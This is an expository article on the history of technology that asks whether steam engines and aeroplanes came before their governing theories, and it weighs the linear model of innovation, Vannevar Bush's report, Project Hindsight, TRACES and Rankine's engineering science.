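# Whether engineering practice preceded scientific theory in aeronautics and power technology

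## The question and the basic ideas

Historians of technology have long disagreed about whether engineers built the main machines of the industrial age before scientists could explain them, or built them by applying existing science. Most of the argument is about the steam engine and the aeroplane. In both cases, on the usual dating, working devices came before the theory that now explains them.

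Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump in England in 1698, and in 1712 an engine by Thomas Newcomen, a Dartmouth ironmonger, began working near Birmingham. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat, work and the limits on turning one into the other, was not settled until the 1850s. The historian Eugene Ferguson, in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, dates a clear understanding of the engine's thermodynamics to around 1860, while the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* describes the science as well established soon after 1850. By either date, steam engines had been in use for well over a century.

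The gap between practice and theory was shorter for the aeroplane. On 17 December 1903 the brothers Orville and Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, flew a powered machine on the North Carolina coast. The longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet, according to the brothers' *The Early History of the Airplane*. A usable theory of wings came later. The aerodynamicist John Anderson (Physics Today, 2005) credits the first practical calculations of a wing section's properties to a theory that the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl developed during the First World War.

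People at the time noticed that theory was lacking. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were "directed almost by chance". *Could the Coandă effect be called the Young effect?* (2011) quotes Octave Chanute, the glider pioneer who encouraged the Wrights, longing for a great physicist to "bring order out of chaos in aerodynamics".

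Historians care about the order of events because both cases seem to contradict the linear model, the view that basic science leads to applied research, then to development and use. Some AI researchers now argue from the same histories because engineers are building AI systems that no theory yet explains. These researchers want to know how to approach AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

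### Three claims in one word

"Practice preceded theory" can mean any of these:

- Practice came earlier in time: the device worked before the theory existed.
- Inventors did not need the theory to invent the device.
- Engineers did not need the theory to improve the device.

People easily confuse these claims, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Once everyone agrees which device and which theory to date, dates settle the claim about time, but not the claim about invention, because a theory can exist without the inventors using it. Salmon (2026), in *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier*, dates the first mathematical version of the modern theory of lift to the work of the German mathematician Martin Kutta in 1902, a year before the Wrights flew. A theory of the wing was therefore already in print, but by their own account the Wrights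 designed their wings using numbers from their own tests.

"Not needed" is also a stronger claim than "not used". An inventor may use a piece of science that someone else could have done without, so the historian has to argue about what would have happened if the inventor had not known it. Letters and notebooks show what an inventor knew, but they are much weaker evidence of what the inventor could have done without that knowledge.

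Crawford (2018), an essayist on the history of technology, writes that thermodynamics "is needed to optimize an engine, but not to invent it". This cannot be true of every improvement. Ferguson describes how the engineer John Smeaton found the best proportions and operating conditions for Newcomen's engine by methodical testing, some fifty years before Carnot wrote. James Watt's much more efficient engine also came before thermodynamics. Crawford's claim is more plausible for the later gains that engineers would have found slowly or missed without knowing where the limits lay.

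The device may also have led to the theory. The philosopher Stephen Gaukroger (2023), in *Does science get the credit for too much?*, treats this as a separate question from whether technology can exist without science. The steam engine is the obvious candidate, since Carnot began with engines already at work in mines, ships and mills and asked what they had in common.

### Theory, measurement and practice

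Theory here means a general account that lets someone calculate how a device will behave before it is built. Carnot used a similar standard. Machines driven by muscle, falling water or wind already had what he called a complete theory, because mechanics covered every such machine: "All cases are foreseen". Heat engines had no comparable theory, and he set out to supply one.

Practice means designing, building, testing and running devices, with or without a theory of them. It therefore includes measurement, the part most easily mistaken for theory. An engineer who tests fifty wing shapes and tabulates the results can use them to calculate the size of a new wing, which looks like applied science, but the results may not hold for a wing unlike those tested. The Wrights began with tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. According to NASA's teaching pages on the brothers, Lilienthal's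 figures were correct for his own wings, which had a rather short span and an elliptical outline, but did not carry over to the Wrights' long, thin rectangular ones. The brothers had no theory of wings from which to calculate how much difference the outline made, so they had to build a wind tunnel and measure again.

The Wrights' 1903 machine shows how much the answer depends on these definitions. They designed its wings from tables they had made by measuring nearly 50 model surfaces at angles from zero to 45 degrees. They hoped to borrow a propeller theory from marine engineers, but the engineers had only rules of thumb. So the Wrights spent months debating how a propeller works, treating the blade as a wing that travels in a spiral, and then built their first propellers "entirely from calculation". These turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than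 earlier experimenters had achieved.

Whether practice came before theory in the Wrights' machine depends on what counts as theory. If the word means only an explanation of lift from the physics of moving air, practice came first for both the wings and the propellers. On the definition used here, practice came first for the wings, which were based on measurement, but not for the propellers. Those came from a general account that allowed calculation in advance, although the brothers used figures from their wind tunnel in the calculations. If any systematic measurement counts as science, science came first throughout. Gaukroger writes that the Wrights worked "largely by trial and error", which is defensible on the strictest definition of theory but hard to reconcile with the propellers on the other two. In much of the disagreement in this field, the parties likewise accept the same facts but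 define "theory" differently.

### How a heat engine turns heat into work

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into mechanical work, and releases the rest to something colder. Engineers call the share that becomes work the engine's efficiency. *Heat Engines*, a textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida, uses the example of a lawn mower with an efficiency of 25 per cent. For every unit of work it does, the mower releases three units of heat into the air.

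Newcomen's atmospheric engine did this by using the weight of the air to push a piston. The piston hung in an upright cylinder from one end of a large rocking beam, and the rods of the mine pump hung from the other. Steam from a boiler filled the cylinder at barely more than atmospheric pressure. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. The steam condensed to a much smaller volume of water, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere pushed the piston down, and the beam lifted the pump rods. Fresh steam then entered, the heavy rods sank back, and the cycle began again. According to Ferguson, the first engine had a cylinder 21 inches across, made 14 strokes a minute and produced about six horsepower.

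Carnot saw that every heat engine needs a cold body as much as a hot one, just as a steam engine needs cold water as well as fire. If everything around the engine were as hot as its furnace, he argued, nothing could condense the steam, and the heat would be useless. An engine produces work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one, so any difference in temperature can be used to produce work. This allowed him to ask whether the power obtainable from a given quantity of heat has a limit, and whether another substance would do better than steam. Engineers could not answer these questions by adjusting valves. According to thermodynamics, there is a limit, which depends only on the two temperatures and is the same for every substance.

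Carnot's one large mistake was to treat heat as a substance, caloric, that passes through an engine without loss, much as water passes over a mill wheel. In fact some of the heat becomes work, but physicists established this only around 1850. Writers therefore disagree about when the theory began. The philosopher of science John Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits Carnot's book of 1824 with creating the new science. Others date it to the corrected theory, a generation later.

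| Date | Devices | Theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1640s–1650s | | Torricelli, Pascal and von Guericke show that the air exerts pressure |
| 1690 | Papin publishes a design for a piston moved by condensing steam | |
| 1698 | Savery patents his steam pump | |
| 1712 | Newcomen's engine at work | |
| 1769 | Watt patents a more efficient engine | |
| Early 1800s | Trevithick builds high-pressure engines | |
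| 1824 | | Carnot's general account of heat engines |
| 1850s | | Thermodynamics in settled form |

As the top row of the table shows, the science of air pressure preceded Newcomen by half a century, although thermodynamics came long after him. The historian H. Floris Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, treats the science of air pressure as central to the engine. Whether practice or science came first in steam power therefore depends on which theory is meant.

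### How a wing holds an aircraft up

An aerofoil is the shape of a wing's cross-section from front to back. Propeller blades and the blades in a jet engine's compressor also have aerofoil sections. As the wing moves, it turns the passing air downwards, and the air pushes back on the wing. NASA stresses that both the upper and lower surfaces turn the air. A popular but mistaken explanation is that the air simply bounces off the underside.

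Engineers divide the air's force on the wing into two parts. Lift acts at right angles to the wing's path and, in level flight, holds the aircraft up. Drag acts against the wing's motion, and the engine has to overcome it. A good wing gives a lot of lift for little drag.

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Tilting the front edge up increases the lift, almost in proportion to the angle up to about ten degrees. Past a certain angle, the air breaks away from the upper surface and the lift drops abruptly, which pilots call a stall. The illustration in NASA's *Effects of Inclination on Lift Interactive* shows air still following an aerofoil tilted at ten degrees, and the same aerofoil stalled at twenty. The page adds that the stalling angle is very difficult to predict mathematically and that engineers usually find it in a wind tunnel. Engineers therefore still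 need some measurements, even with a mature theory of wings.

Mathematicians of the eighteenth century could describe the flow of an ideal fluid, one without friction, but their equations gave no drag on a body moving steadily through it, which is false of air. In the nineteenth century Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes added friction, but nobody could solve the resulting equations for a practical wing. Two ideas made the problem manageable. One was circulation, a measure of the net rotation of the flow around a wing. Air passes over the top of a lifting wing faster than underneath, as if a rotating flow had been added to the straight one, and one can calculate the lift from the strength of that rotation. The other was Prandtl's boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the surface in which friction matters. The ideal-fluid equations work well enough outside this layer, and a simplified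 form of the Navier-Stokes equations gives the friction inside it and helps to show where the flow will break away from the surface.

| Date | Devices | Theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1700s | | Bernoulli, d'Alembert and Euler describe ideal fluids |
| 1822–1845 | | Navier and Stokes add friction |
| 1890s | Lilienthal's gliders | |
| 1902 | The Wrights' third glider makes nearly 1,000 flights | Kutta puts circulation into mathematical form |
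| 1903 | The Wrights' powered aeroplane | |
| 1904 | | Prandtl presents the boundary layer |
| 1906–1907 | | Joukowski and Lanchester publish on circulation |
| 1918–1919 | | Prandtl publishes his wing theory |
| 1928 | | Glauert publishes a correction for high speeds |
| 1947 | The Bell X-1 flies faster than sound | |

How long aeroplanes flew without a theory depends on what counts as having one. Salmon considers the circulation theory complete and ready for use by 1906, three years after the first powered flight. According to Anderson in Physics Today, designers had no calculations they could apply to an aerofoil until the First World War, and industry did not make serious use of the boundary layer to predict drag until the late 1920s. The gap is three years if one counts publication, more than ten if one counts practical calculation, and about twenty-five if one counts aircraft builders'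 reliance on Prandtl's boundary-layer account of friction.

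## The view that science comes first

The best-known form of the view that science comes first is the linear model, in which basic research, done with no particular application in mind, leads to applied research, then to development and finally to practical use. Radio is often given as an example. In the 1860s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published equations implying that electromagnetic waves could travel through space. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in his laboratory in the late 1880s, and within a decade Guglielmo Marconi was using them to send messages.

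People who hold the model believe that these steps usually come in this order and that each step depends on the one before. The second claim is more controversial.

### Bush's case for basic research

The source usually cited for the model is Vannevar Bush's *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945). Bush, an engineer, ran the US government's wartime research office, and President Roosevelt had asked him how the government should support research in peacetime. Bush answered that the government should pay for basic research, mainly in universities, because new industries and new jobs depended on the results.

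Vannevar Bush argued that basic research produces general knowledge, which helps with many practical problems without completely solving any of them, and that applied research supplies the complete answers. He called the general knowledge "scientific capital". In his view, new products rest on new principles, which come from "research in the purest realms of science". He therefore called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and argued that industry would eventually stagnate in a country that neglected it for long.

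Bush credited science with penicillin and radar, and with industries such as radio, rayon and plastics, which employed large numbers of Americans by 1939 and had not existed twenty years earlier. He did not trace any of these industries to a particular discovery. He argued more fully for letting scientists choose their own subjects. He reasoned that nobody can predict which basic research will prove useful, but some of it is certain to, and that many important discoveries came from experiments with quite different purposes. Bush also thought that practical work would crowd out basic research wherever the two were mixed. In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes compares this belief to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good.

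Bush applied some of this only to his own time. In the nineteenth century, he wrote, "Yankee mechanical ingenuity" could greatly advance technology by building largely on the discoveries of European scientists, but "now the situation is different". An early engine built by craftsmen therefore does not contradict what he said about 1945. It would count against him only if the craftsmen had drawn on no earlier science.

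### Why tinkering might not be enough

Bush asserted that technology would stagnate without basic research, but did not explain why practical people could not find what they needed for themselves. The best explanation is that they search by trial and error. They change something, check whether the device works better, and keep the change if it does. This works well when somebody might think of trying the right change. But some devices depend on facts that nobody would guess, or that contradict common sense, and tinkering would never lead anyone to look for them.

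Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* (2020) quotes the economist Richard Nelson, who used radio to make this point. He thought it very unlikely that mid-nineteenth-century scientists trying to improve long-range communication would have come up with Maxwell's equations; they would more probably have worked on the telegraph. Cohen makes a similar argument about the vacuum in the first steam engines, and one could make it about the swept wings of fast aircraft.

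Nelson's other example was the X-ray. He doubted, plausibly, that scientists looking for a way to see inside the body would ever have found it. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895 while experimenting with electrical discharges, and he had no theory that predicted them. The example is a good argument for paying scientists to follow their curiosity, but it does not show that a theory has to come before a device. Radio is better evidence for that, because Maxwell had predicted the waves from his equations before anyone knowingly produced them.

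The argument that science comes first is strongest for devices that give no sign of success until most of the parts are in place. A radio transmitter seems to do nothing until somebody has built a receiver, and without Maxwell's theory or Hertz's experiments, an inventor would have had no reason to suspect there were waves to receive. Tinkerers do find things that nobody would have guessed, but they often have more to guide them. Charles Goodyear spent years trying to make a rubber that would not soften in the heat or turn brittle in the cold before he hit on treating it with sulphur, but he could test each batch and knew what an improvement would look like.

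Science may also be necessary for getting beyond a first success. Works in Progress gives the example of vaccines. The smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, but nobody made a vaccine for any other disease for almost ninety years, until researchers had the germ theory. Bush had this kind of stagnation in mind. The delay is evidence only about improving and extending an invention, however, since people made the original vaccine without the theory.

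### Bunge on the theory of flight

The philosopher Mario Bunge also argued that technology depends on science, but he looked at engineers' theories instead of their devices. In *Technology as Applied Science*, Bunge (1966) objected to people who mistake technologies for crafts and regard them as free of theory. He argued that engineers do have theories, and that a theory of how a device behaves is an earlier scientific theory applied to conditions close to real ones. He considered the theory of flight, for example, to be essentially an application of fluid dynamics.

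Bunge was largely right about flight. Both the circulation theory of lift and Prandtl's boundary layer theory start from equations that mathematicians had written down long before anyone flew. But his claim is about the origin of the theory of flight, not of the aeroplane. Even if the Wrights had flown without using any fluid dynamics, the later theory of flight would still have been an application of it.

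Thermodynamics fits Bunge's claim less well, since Carnot worked out his general account by thinking about engines, and no earlier science contained it.

*A Neglected Topic* describes Bunge's article as the classic statement of the view that technology is applied science, and says that this view dominated science policy in the decades after the Second World War. The view may also explain why philosophers paid so little attention to what engineers know, since there is little left to study if engineering knowledge is only science put to use. But Scarano points out in *The Inverse Approach to Technologies* that Bunge himself thought technology had other components besides science.

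### Where the model came from

The idea of a sequence from research to production appeared in print well before Bush's report. The historian Benoît Godin (2009), in *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)*, traces the first full version to Maurice Holland, who directed the engineering and industrial research division of the US National Research Council. Scientists had set up the Council in 1916 to advise the government during the First World War. After the war, Holland took part in the Council's campaign to persuade companies to open research laboratories.

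In 1928 Holland published what he called the "research cycle", a sequence of seven steps from pure science to mass production. He argued that companies should invest in research because it shortens the delay between discovery and production. He supported this with short histories of five modern industries. His history of electricity runs from Alessandro Volta's discovery of current, through William Sturgeon's electromagnet and Michael Faraday's dynamo, to Siemens, Edison and an industry worth $25 billion. He contrasted these industries with older ones such as textiles, whose technology, by his account, had hardly changed since ancient Egypt.

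This is weak as history. According to Godin, Holland's sequence for the automobile, one of his five industries, begins with George Selden, a patent lawyer and inventor, and includes no scientist. Holland also counted Faraday's work of 1831 as an invention, while Works in Progress counts Faraday's work of the same year as the scientific discovery on which the electric generator depends. If a historian can classify the same work as either science or invention, almost any industry will appear to follow the sequence.

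| Version | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| Holland, 1928 | Pure science research; applied research; invention; industrial research (development); industrial application; standardization; mass production |
| R. Stevens, of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, 1941 | Pure science research; applied research; bench research; pilot plant; production |
| US National Science Foundation, early 1950s | Basic research; applied research; development |

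Bush probably knew this way of thinking well, since he chaired Holland's division from 1936 to 1940. He also had political reasons to stress the value of undirected research. *A Road Not Taken* (Backhouse and Maas, 2017) describes how Senator Harley Kilgore had introduced bills to fund science through a board of different interest groups and to make the results a national resource instead of private patents. Bush and his allies regarded this as political interference. If nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful, politicians have less reason to direct it. Bush's motive does not make his argument wrong, but he was making a case for a funding policy, which should not be read as a careful history of invention.

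Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was secretary of one of the committees that prepared material for Bush. According to Godin, Maclaurin turned the sequence into a serious economic theory, using a much better documented history of the radio industry than Holland's.

In an earlier article, *The Linear model of innovation* (2006), Godin describes the model as the work of three groups. Scientists connected basic research to applied research, business schools added development, and economists added production and diffusion. He argues that statistics are one of the main reasons the model has survived. Governments collect figures under the headings of basic research, applied research and development, so officials who use those figures have to think in the same categories, whether or not they believe that one leads to the next.

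### Whether anyone believed it

In 1991 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote, in a passage reprinted by Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead." The historian David Edgerton argues in his 2004 essay *"The linear model" did not exist* that hardly anyone held the model in the form its critics attack. He writes elsewhere that academics would not "be seen dead" advocating it, and that most define their own position against it. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) likewise argues that many of the criticisms rest on loose interpretations, although some are sound.

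Bush's report partly supports Edgerton. Bush wrote that science could be effective only "as a member of a team", and he described much government research as falling between basic and applied. But he also wrote, without noting exceptions, that new products and processes are founded on principles from pure research. Read literally, that claim is very close to the model critics describe.

The National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950 after Bush had proposed such an agency, went further. In its second annual report, quoted in Works in Progress, the Foundation described a sequence of basic research, applied research and development in which "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding". It warned that without basic research, technology would be limited to "minor improvements and refinements of obsolete processes and equipment". At least one important institution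 therefore stated the model plainly and used it to justify its own existence. The passage leaves open whether engineers' problems can also lead to new science, so it claims less than some critics suggest.

Edgerton and Godin disagree less than the title of Edgerton's essay implies. Edgerton accepts that the model is "embedded in our histories", even though nobody will defend it. In *Invention* (2008) he describes a common view that academic science has been the main source of new technologies since the late nineteenth century. Historians who start from that view tend to write about the technologies that fit it. Godin similarly finds that the model survives in government statistics without anyone having to argue for it.

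American policy still shows its influence. In *Science*, a report to President Trump, Kratsios (2026), the director of the White House science office, calls the linear model "a simplification even then" and complains that many federal programmes still assume that basic research happens in universities and development in industry. Although he rejects the model, he still has to use its categories, and his report charts spending on "basic" research by who pays for it and who carries it out.

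Goodyear's rubber is enough to refute the linear model as a rule for every invention, and few people now defend it in that form. A weaker view is worth testing on engines and aircraft. It holds that the most important devices could not have been invented without scientific results, and that engineers eventually run out of improvements unless scientists supply new knowledge.

The view that science comes first implies that inventors needed theory to invent the device. Bush's prediction of stagnation also requires that engineers needed theory to improve it. Dates alone can refute the view, since any science that inventors needed must have existed before the device, but they cannot prove it.

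To refute the view for a particular device, a historian would have to show that its inventors relied on no earlier scientific result, including any that reached them second-hand through books, instruments or older machines. The best evidence against Bush's prediction would be a technology that engineers kept improving greatly for generations without any new science. A single case of either kind would not settle what is true of technology in general, which requires a count across many inventions. Two American studies of the 1960s, Project Hindsight and TRACES, attempted such a count, with very different results.

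## The view that practice comes first

Critics of the linear model often quote the sentence "Science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science." They usually credit it to Lawrence Henderson, an American physiologist and biochemist who died in 1942, but nobody seems to know where he wrote it, or whether he did. Today in Science History's *Science owes more to the steam engine* mentions no printing earlier than 1960, when the historian Charles Gillispie called it "Henderson's famous quote" and cited no source. Some writers date the sentence to 1917, also without a source, and a few replace "science" with "thermodynamics".

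The version with "thermodynamics" is the safer claim, because that science grew out of engines already in use. The usual version also covers the research on air pressure that preceded Newcomen, and historians disagree about how much he owed to it. Both versions only make a comparison, so someone could accept either and still believe that Newcomen needed science.

### Inventions that owed little to science

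The simplest argument for the view that practice comes first is a list of examples. Gaukroger quotes one from the historian of technology David Channell: movable type, the mechanical clock, guns and gunpowder, metallurgy, the steam engine, textile machines, machine tools, the railway and the automobile. Channell writes that these inventions depended "little, if at all" on scientific knowledge. Gaukroger also cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's remark that the Industrial Revolution produced a chemical industry without chemistry, an iron industry without metallurgy and power machinery without thermodynamics.

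Apart from the steam engine, most of the list is hard to dispute. Gunners used gunpowder for centuries before chemists could explain why it explodes. Even Holland named no scientist in his history of the automobile.

But most of Channell's examples are old. His list omits radio, electric power and nuclear reactors. Edgerton's complaint that historians write about the technologies that suit their view applies here too. The list is also weak evidence against Bush, who made his strongest claims about the twentieth century.

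Some historians dispute that craftsmen were ignorant of science, even in the early period. The economist Peter Klein (2015), in *More on the Linear Model of Science and Technology*, points to Margaret Jacob's work on British industry between 1750 and 1850. Jacob argues from archives that English engineers knew the recent natural science of their day and that it influenced them heavily. If she is right, these engineers did more than tinker, but that would not show that they could have achieved nothing without their reading.

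Gaukroger is mainly interested in who gets the credit. He reports that Vannevar Bush found during the war that his British counterparts treated engineers as socially inferior to scientists, so Bush decided to call all the researchers in his own office scientists. Bush later complained that the public saw the moon landing as a triumph of science when it was "a marvellously skilful engineering job". The story is a good reason not to judge what science contributed by job titles and newspaper headlines. But Gaukroger goes too far when he concludes that the supposed practical benefits of science were "in fact not due to science at all". Channell's examples cannot support that conclusion, and radio is a clear counterexample.

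### How a working device leads to new science

In Mokyr's summary, quoted by Klein, Nathan Rosenberg treats technology as "a field of knowledge by itself", which gives pure research "its instruments and much of its agenda". On this view, scientists often work on a question because engineers have already built something that raises it. Rosenberg's argument does not depend on finding inventions that owed nothing to science.

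Practice can come before theory in a fairly ordinary way. Somebody builds a machine that works, or works worse than it should, and nobody can say why. Because people are making or losing money on the machine, someone is willing to pay for an answer. The machine also produces the effect reliably and on a large scale, which makes the effect easier to study, and the workshops that built the machine can also build measuring equipment.

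Radio astronomy began with an engineering problem. In the early 1930s Bell Telephone Laboratories asked a young engineer, Karl Jansky, to find the source of the static that could disrupt its transatlantic radio-telephone service. Jansky built a large rotating aerial and traced much of the noise to thunderstorms. The rest was a steady hiss, which no astronomer had asked him to look for and which turned out to come from the Milky Way.

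Rosenberg noted that scientists had sometimes declared something impossible and then had to admit that mechanics were already doing it. Gaukroger cites Henri Giffard's steam injector of 1858, which looked to physicists like perpetual motion, as a device that worked long before anyone could explain it.

Gaukroger also quotes the physicist Robert Millikan, who thought that more fundamental advances had come as by-products of better instruments than from a deliberate search for new laws. Millikan's examples include the spectroscope; the cloud chamber, which led to most of what physicists knew about cosmic rays; and the interferometer, which Albert Michelson had before there was a theory of relativity.

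These examples are weaker than they look as evidence about engineers and scientists. Michelson was a physicist, and he built his interferometer to test an idea in physics. The cyclotron's inventor worked out its method of accelerating particles from the known laws of electromagnetism. Millikan also includes Carnot's reversible engine, an ideal machine that nobody could build. His list is good evidence that scientists often can't make a discovery until they have the right instrument, but many of these instruments could not have been built without earlier discoveries.

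The philosopher Peter Janich went furthest, arguing in the 1970s that natural science is a secondary consequence of technology. Gaukroger does not go that far, and Jansky's case is a reason not to. Jansky could detect radio waves from the Milky Way only because engineers had developed radio, which depended on the scientific work of Maxwell and Hertz.

Someone who believes that science comes first can accept nearly everything Rosenberg says about how devices lead to science, because it doesn't explain how people came to build the first device. Rosenberg's argument is a stronger objection to Bush's policy of protecting basic research from practical work. If many of the best scientific questions come from practical work, scientists kept well away from it would miss them.

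### Project Hindsight

One could cite examples indefinitely, so in the 1960s two American agencies tried counting instead. The first was the Defense Department, which wanted to know whether its spending on research had paid off. Between 1963 and 1967 it sent teams of scientists and engineers, mostly its own staff, to investigate 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines and a transport aircraft.

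Each team compared a piece of equipment with the older one it replaced to find what was new. The team then asked the engineers where they had got each new idea and traced it back through the people and documents they named until it reached the originator. The teams called a new idea, together with the work that first tested it, an "Event". They documented 710 Events, according to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science.

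Chalmers Sherwin, who had supervised the project, reported that only 0.3 per cent of the Events (about two out of 710) came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. That figure upset university scientists. Nearly 95 per cent of the Events came from people trying to meet a recognised military need.

The teams found few great breakthroughs. *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development* (Bastress, Bovarnick and colleagues, 1965), a pilot study for the project, examined several hundred ideas behind six weapons and classed only two as major, the transistor and a high-temperature shock tube used to study gases. Most of the progress came from modest improvements that depended on one another. For instance, a new torpedo's ability to search quickly for its target was useful only because the torpedo was also faster,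 and that speed required a new fuel, a new motor and a quieter flow of water past the hull.

The 91 per cent figure is much weaker evidence that engineers could do without theory than it sounds, because the project counted a theoretical analysis as technology if an engineer needed it for a design. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reports that less than 16 per cent of the technology Events rested on science done since 1935. The other 84 per cent applied nineteenth-century theory, came from experiment, or needed no scientific explanation. The office gives one figure for all three groups, so we can't tell how many engineers worked without a theory and how many used nineteenth-century theory such as Maxwell's.

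The teams also looked back only as far as about 1945, or 1935 for some of the science. This excluded the wave mechanics that physicists developed in the 1920s, although the project's own summary states that people who knew no wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor.

Asking engineers for their sources has a similar weakness. Bastress and colleagues found that innovators usually did not know which basic science they had drawn on, or who had discovered it, because they had learned it from textbooks. Sherwin accepted this and thought undirected science reached engineers mainly as well-established theory, in handbooks and university courses. He wrote that the results did not call into question its value over fifty years or more.

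### The National Science Foundation's reply

The National Science Foundation had an obvious interest in a different answer. It commissioned a study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago, published as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The institute's researchers charted the main research events behind five innovations. They sorted these into non-mission research, done for the sake of knowledge; mission-oriented research, done with an application in mind; and development. About 70 per cent of the events were non-mission research, and all five histories began with it.

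| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 weapons and other military equipment | Magnetic ferrites, video tape recorder, contraceptive pill, electron microscope, matrix isolation |
| What the researchers traced | Improvements on an older model | The origins of something new |
| Earliest events | About 1945 (1935 for some science) | 1850s |
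| Result | 91% technology, 9% science, of which 0.3 points undirected | About 70% non-mission research |

Ferrites, magnetic materials used in early computer memories, show how much the starting date matters. TRACES begins their history with work on crystals in 1895 and follows it through magnetic theory, ceramics and telecommunications to commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. Hindsight's rules would have excluded most of this history.

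The TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates alone. Twenty years before the innovation, 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission. If the researchers had ignored everything earlier than the twenty-year mark, 21 of those 70 would remain, along with about 20 of the other 30, and non-mission research would make up roughly half of the total.

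Half is still far more than Hindsight found, so the choice of cases and the rules for classifying them must matter a great deal. Hindsight's teams mostly studied upgrades, and they deliberately left out whatever the old and new models had in common, such as the physics behind both the Minuteman I and Minuteman II missiles. The TRACES researchers chose innovations that were new in kind. Two of the five are tools for scientists: the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them. One would expect scientists to have been heavily involved in those. Each TRACES team also classified its own events, without the detailed rules that Hindsight had.

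The two results are therefore compatible. Hindsight is decent evidence that engineers can improve an established technology for ten or twenty years with little new science. This counts against Bush's prediction of stagnation over that period, but not over a longer one. TRACES is evidence that some new kinds of device have a long history of scientific research behind them. It cannot show that the inventors needed all of that research, and its result depends partly on how far back its researchers looked. If they had looked further back, they would have found the glassblowers and pump-makers who equipped the nineteenth-century laboratories.

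### Counting citations in patents

Modern researchers can count links between technology and science on a much larger scale, because patents cite earlier patents and scientific papers. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles and counted the citations separating each patent from the nearest paper. A patent that cites a paper is one step away, and a patent that cites only that patent is two steps away. They could connect 61 per cent of patents to a paper, and 80 per cent of papers cited at least once to a later patent. The usual distance was two to four steps.

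These figures are strong evidence that modern invention and published science are connected, but weaker evidence of which comes first. A patent can cite only work that already exists, so every link in the study runs from an earlier paper to a later patent. The method would therefore miss a case like Jansky's, in which a commercial device led to the science.

A citation is also a poor record of what an inventor used. Applicants and their lawyers cite papers partly to show how an invention differs from earlier work, and patent examiners add papers that the inventor may never have read. Engineers who rely on textbook theory, like those in the Hindsight pilot study, may cite no source for it. A chain of four citations may connect two pieces of work that have almost nothing in common. Since the patents all come from recent decades, the study has no bearing on Newcomen or the Wrights.

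## The view that engineering has a science of its own

A third group of writers thinks that engineers, besides using scientists' results and skills learned on the job, have systematic knowledge of their own, which they produced because they needed it for design. Physicists had little reason to look for this knowledge, and apprentices could not pick it up by watching. People who argue about whether science or practice came first usually assume that engineers have only the other two kinds of knowledge.

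The science that engineering is said to have of its own is usually called engineering science. The term comes from William John Macquorn Rankine, a Scottish civil engineer and physicist who helped found thermodynamics. He became professor of civil engineering and mechanics at Glasgow in 1855, when few people in Britain thought a university was the place to learn engineering.

### Rankine at Glasgow

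Engineers were doubtful because they had managed without universities. Meade (2015), in *Rankine's Manuals and the Disciplining of 'Engineering Science' in Nineteenth-century Britain*, writes that almost every member of the main engineering societies in 1850 had learned the trade in an experienced engineer's office. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the railway and ship designer, had benefited from theoretical training, but he warned against French books on practical mechanics and thought a few hours in a blacksmith's shop would teach more.

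Glasgow's professors had a financial reason to object to the engineering chair that Queen Victoria founded there in 1840, the first in Britain. They lived on students' fees, while the chair's holder would have a government salary. They refused to give Lewis Gordon, the first holder, a room to lecture in. He got one for a time but attracted few students, and he resigned in 1855, blaming the jealousy of the professors of mathematics and natural philosophy.

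Some of the professors then tried to have the salary, £275 a year, spent on something of "greater and more immediate importance" (motion quoted in Marsden 1992, *Engineering science in Glasgow*). They failed, and Rankine took up the chair that November.

Rankine gave his inaugural lecture on the harmony of theory and practice in mechanics, and later reprinted it at the front of *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* (1858). He blamed the ancient Greeks for the belief that the heavens obey exact laws, which philosophers can reason out, while machines on earth obey rough rules that only experience can teach. Rankine thought the same laws governed both, but he distinguished three kinds of knowledge about mechanics: scientific, practical, and knowledge of how to apply scientific principles to practical purposes.

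Rankine thought that someone with this last kind of knowledge could plan a structure without copying an existing one, calculate a machine's best possible performance, and tell whether a workshop rule rested on reason, custom or a mistake. He also pointed out that engineers often cannot wait for complete evidence, whereas scientists can leave a question open for years. Someone building a bridge has to decide how thick to make the iron.

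Rankine also had political reasons to describe engineering as a subject halfway between physics and the workshop, whether or not the description was accurate. Such a subject did not much threaten either professors or engineers. He assured the professors that he would teach only the parts of science that had practical uses, and he assured engineers that he would not compete with apprenticeship. The university advised his students to spend two or three summers in offices, workshops or construction works.

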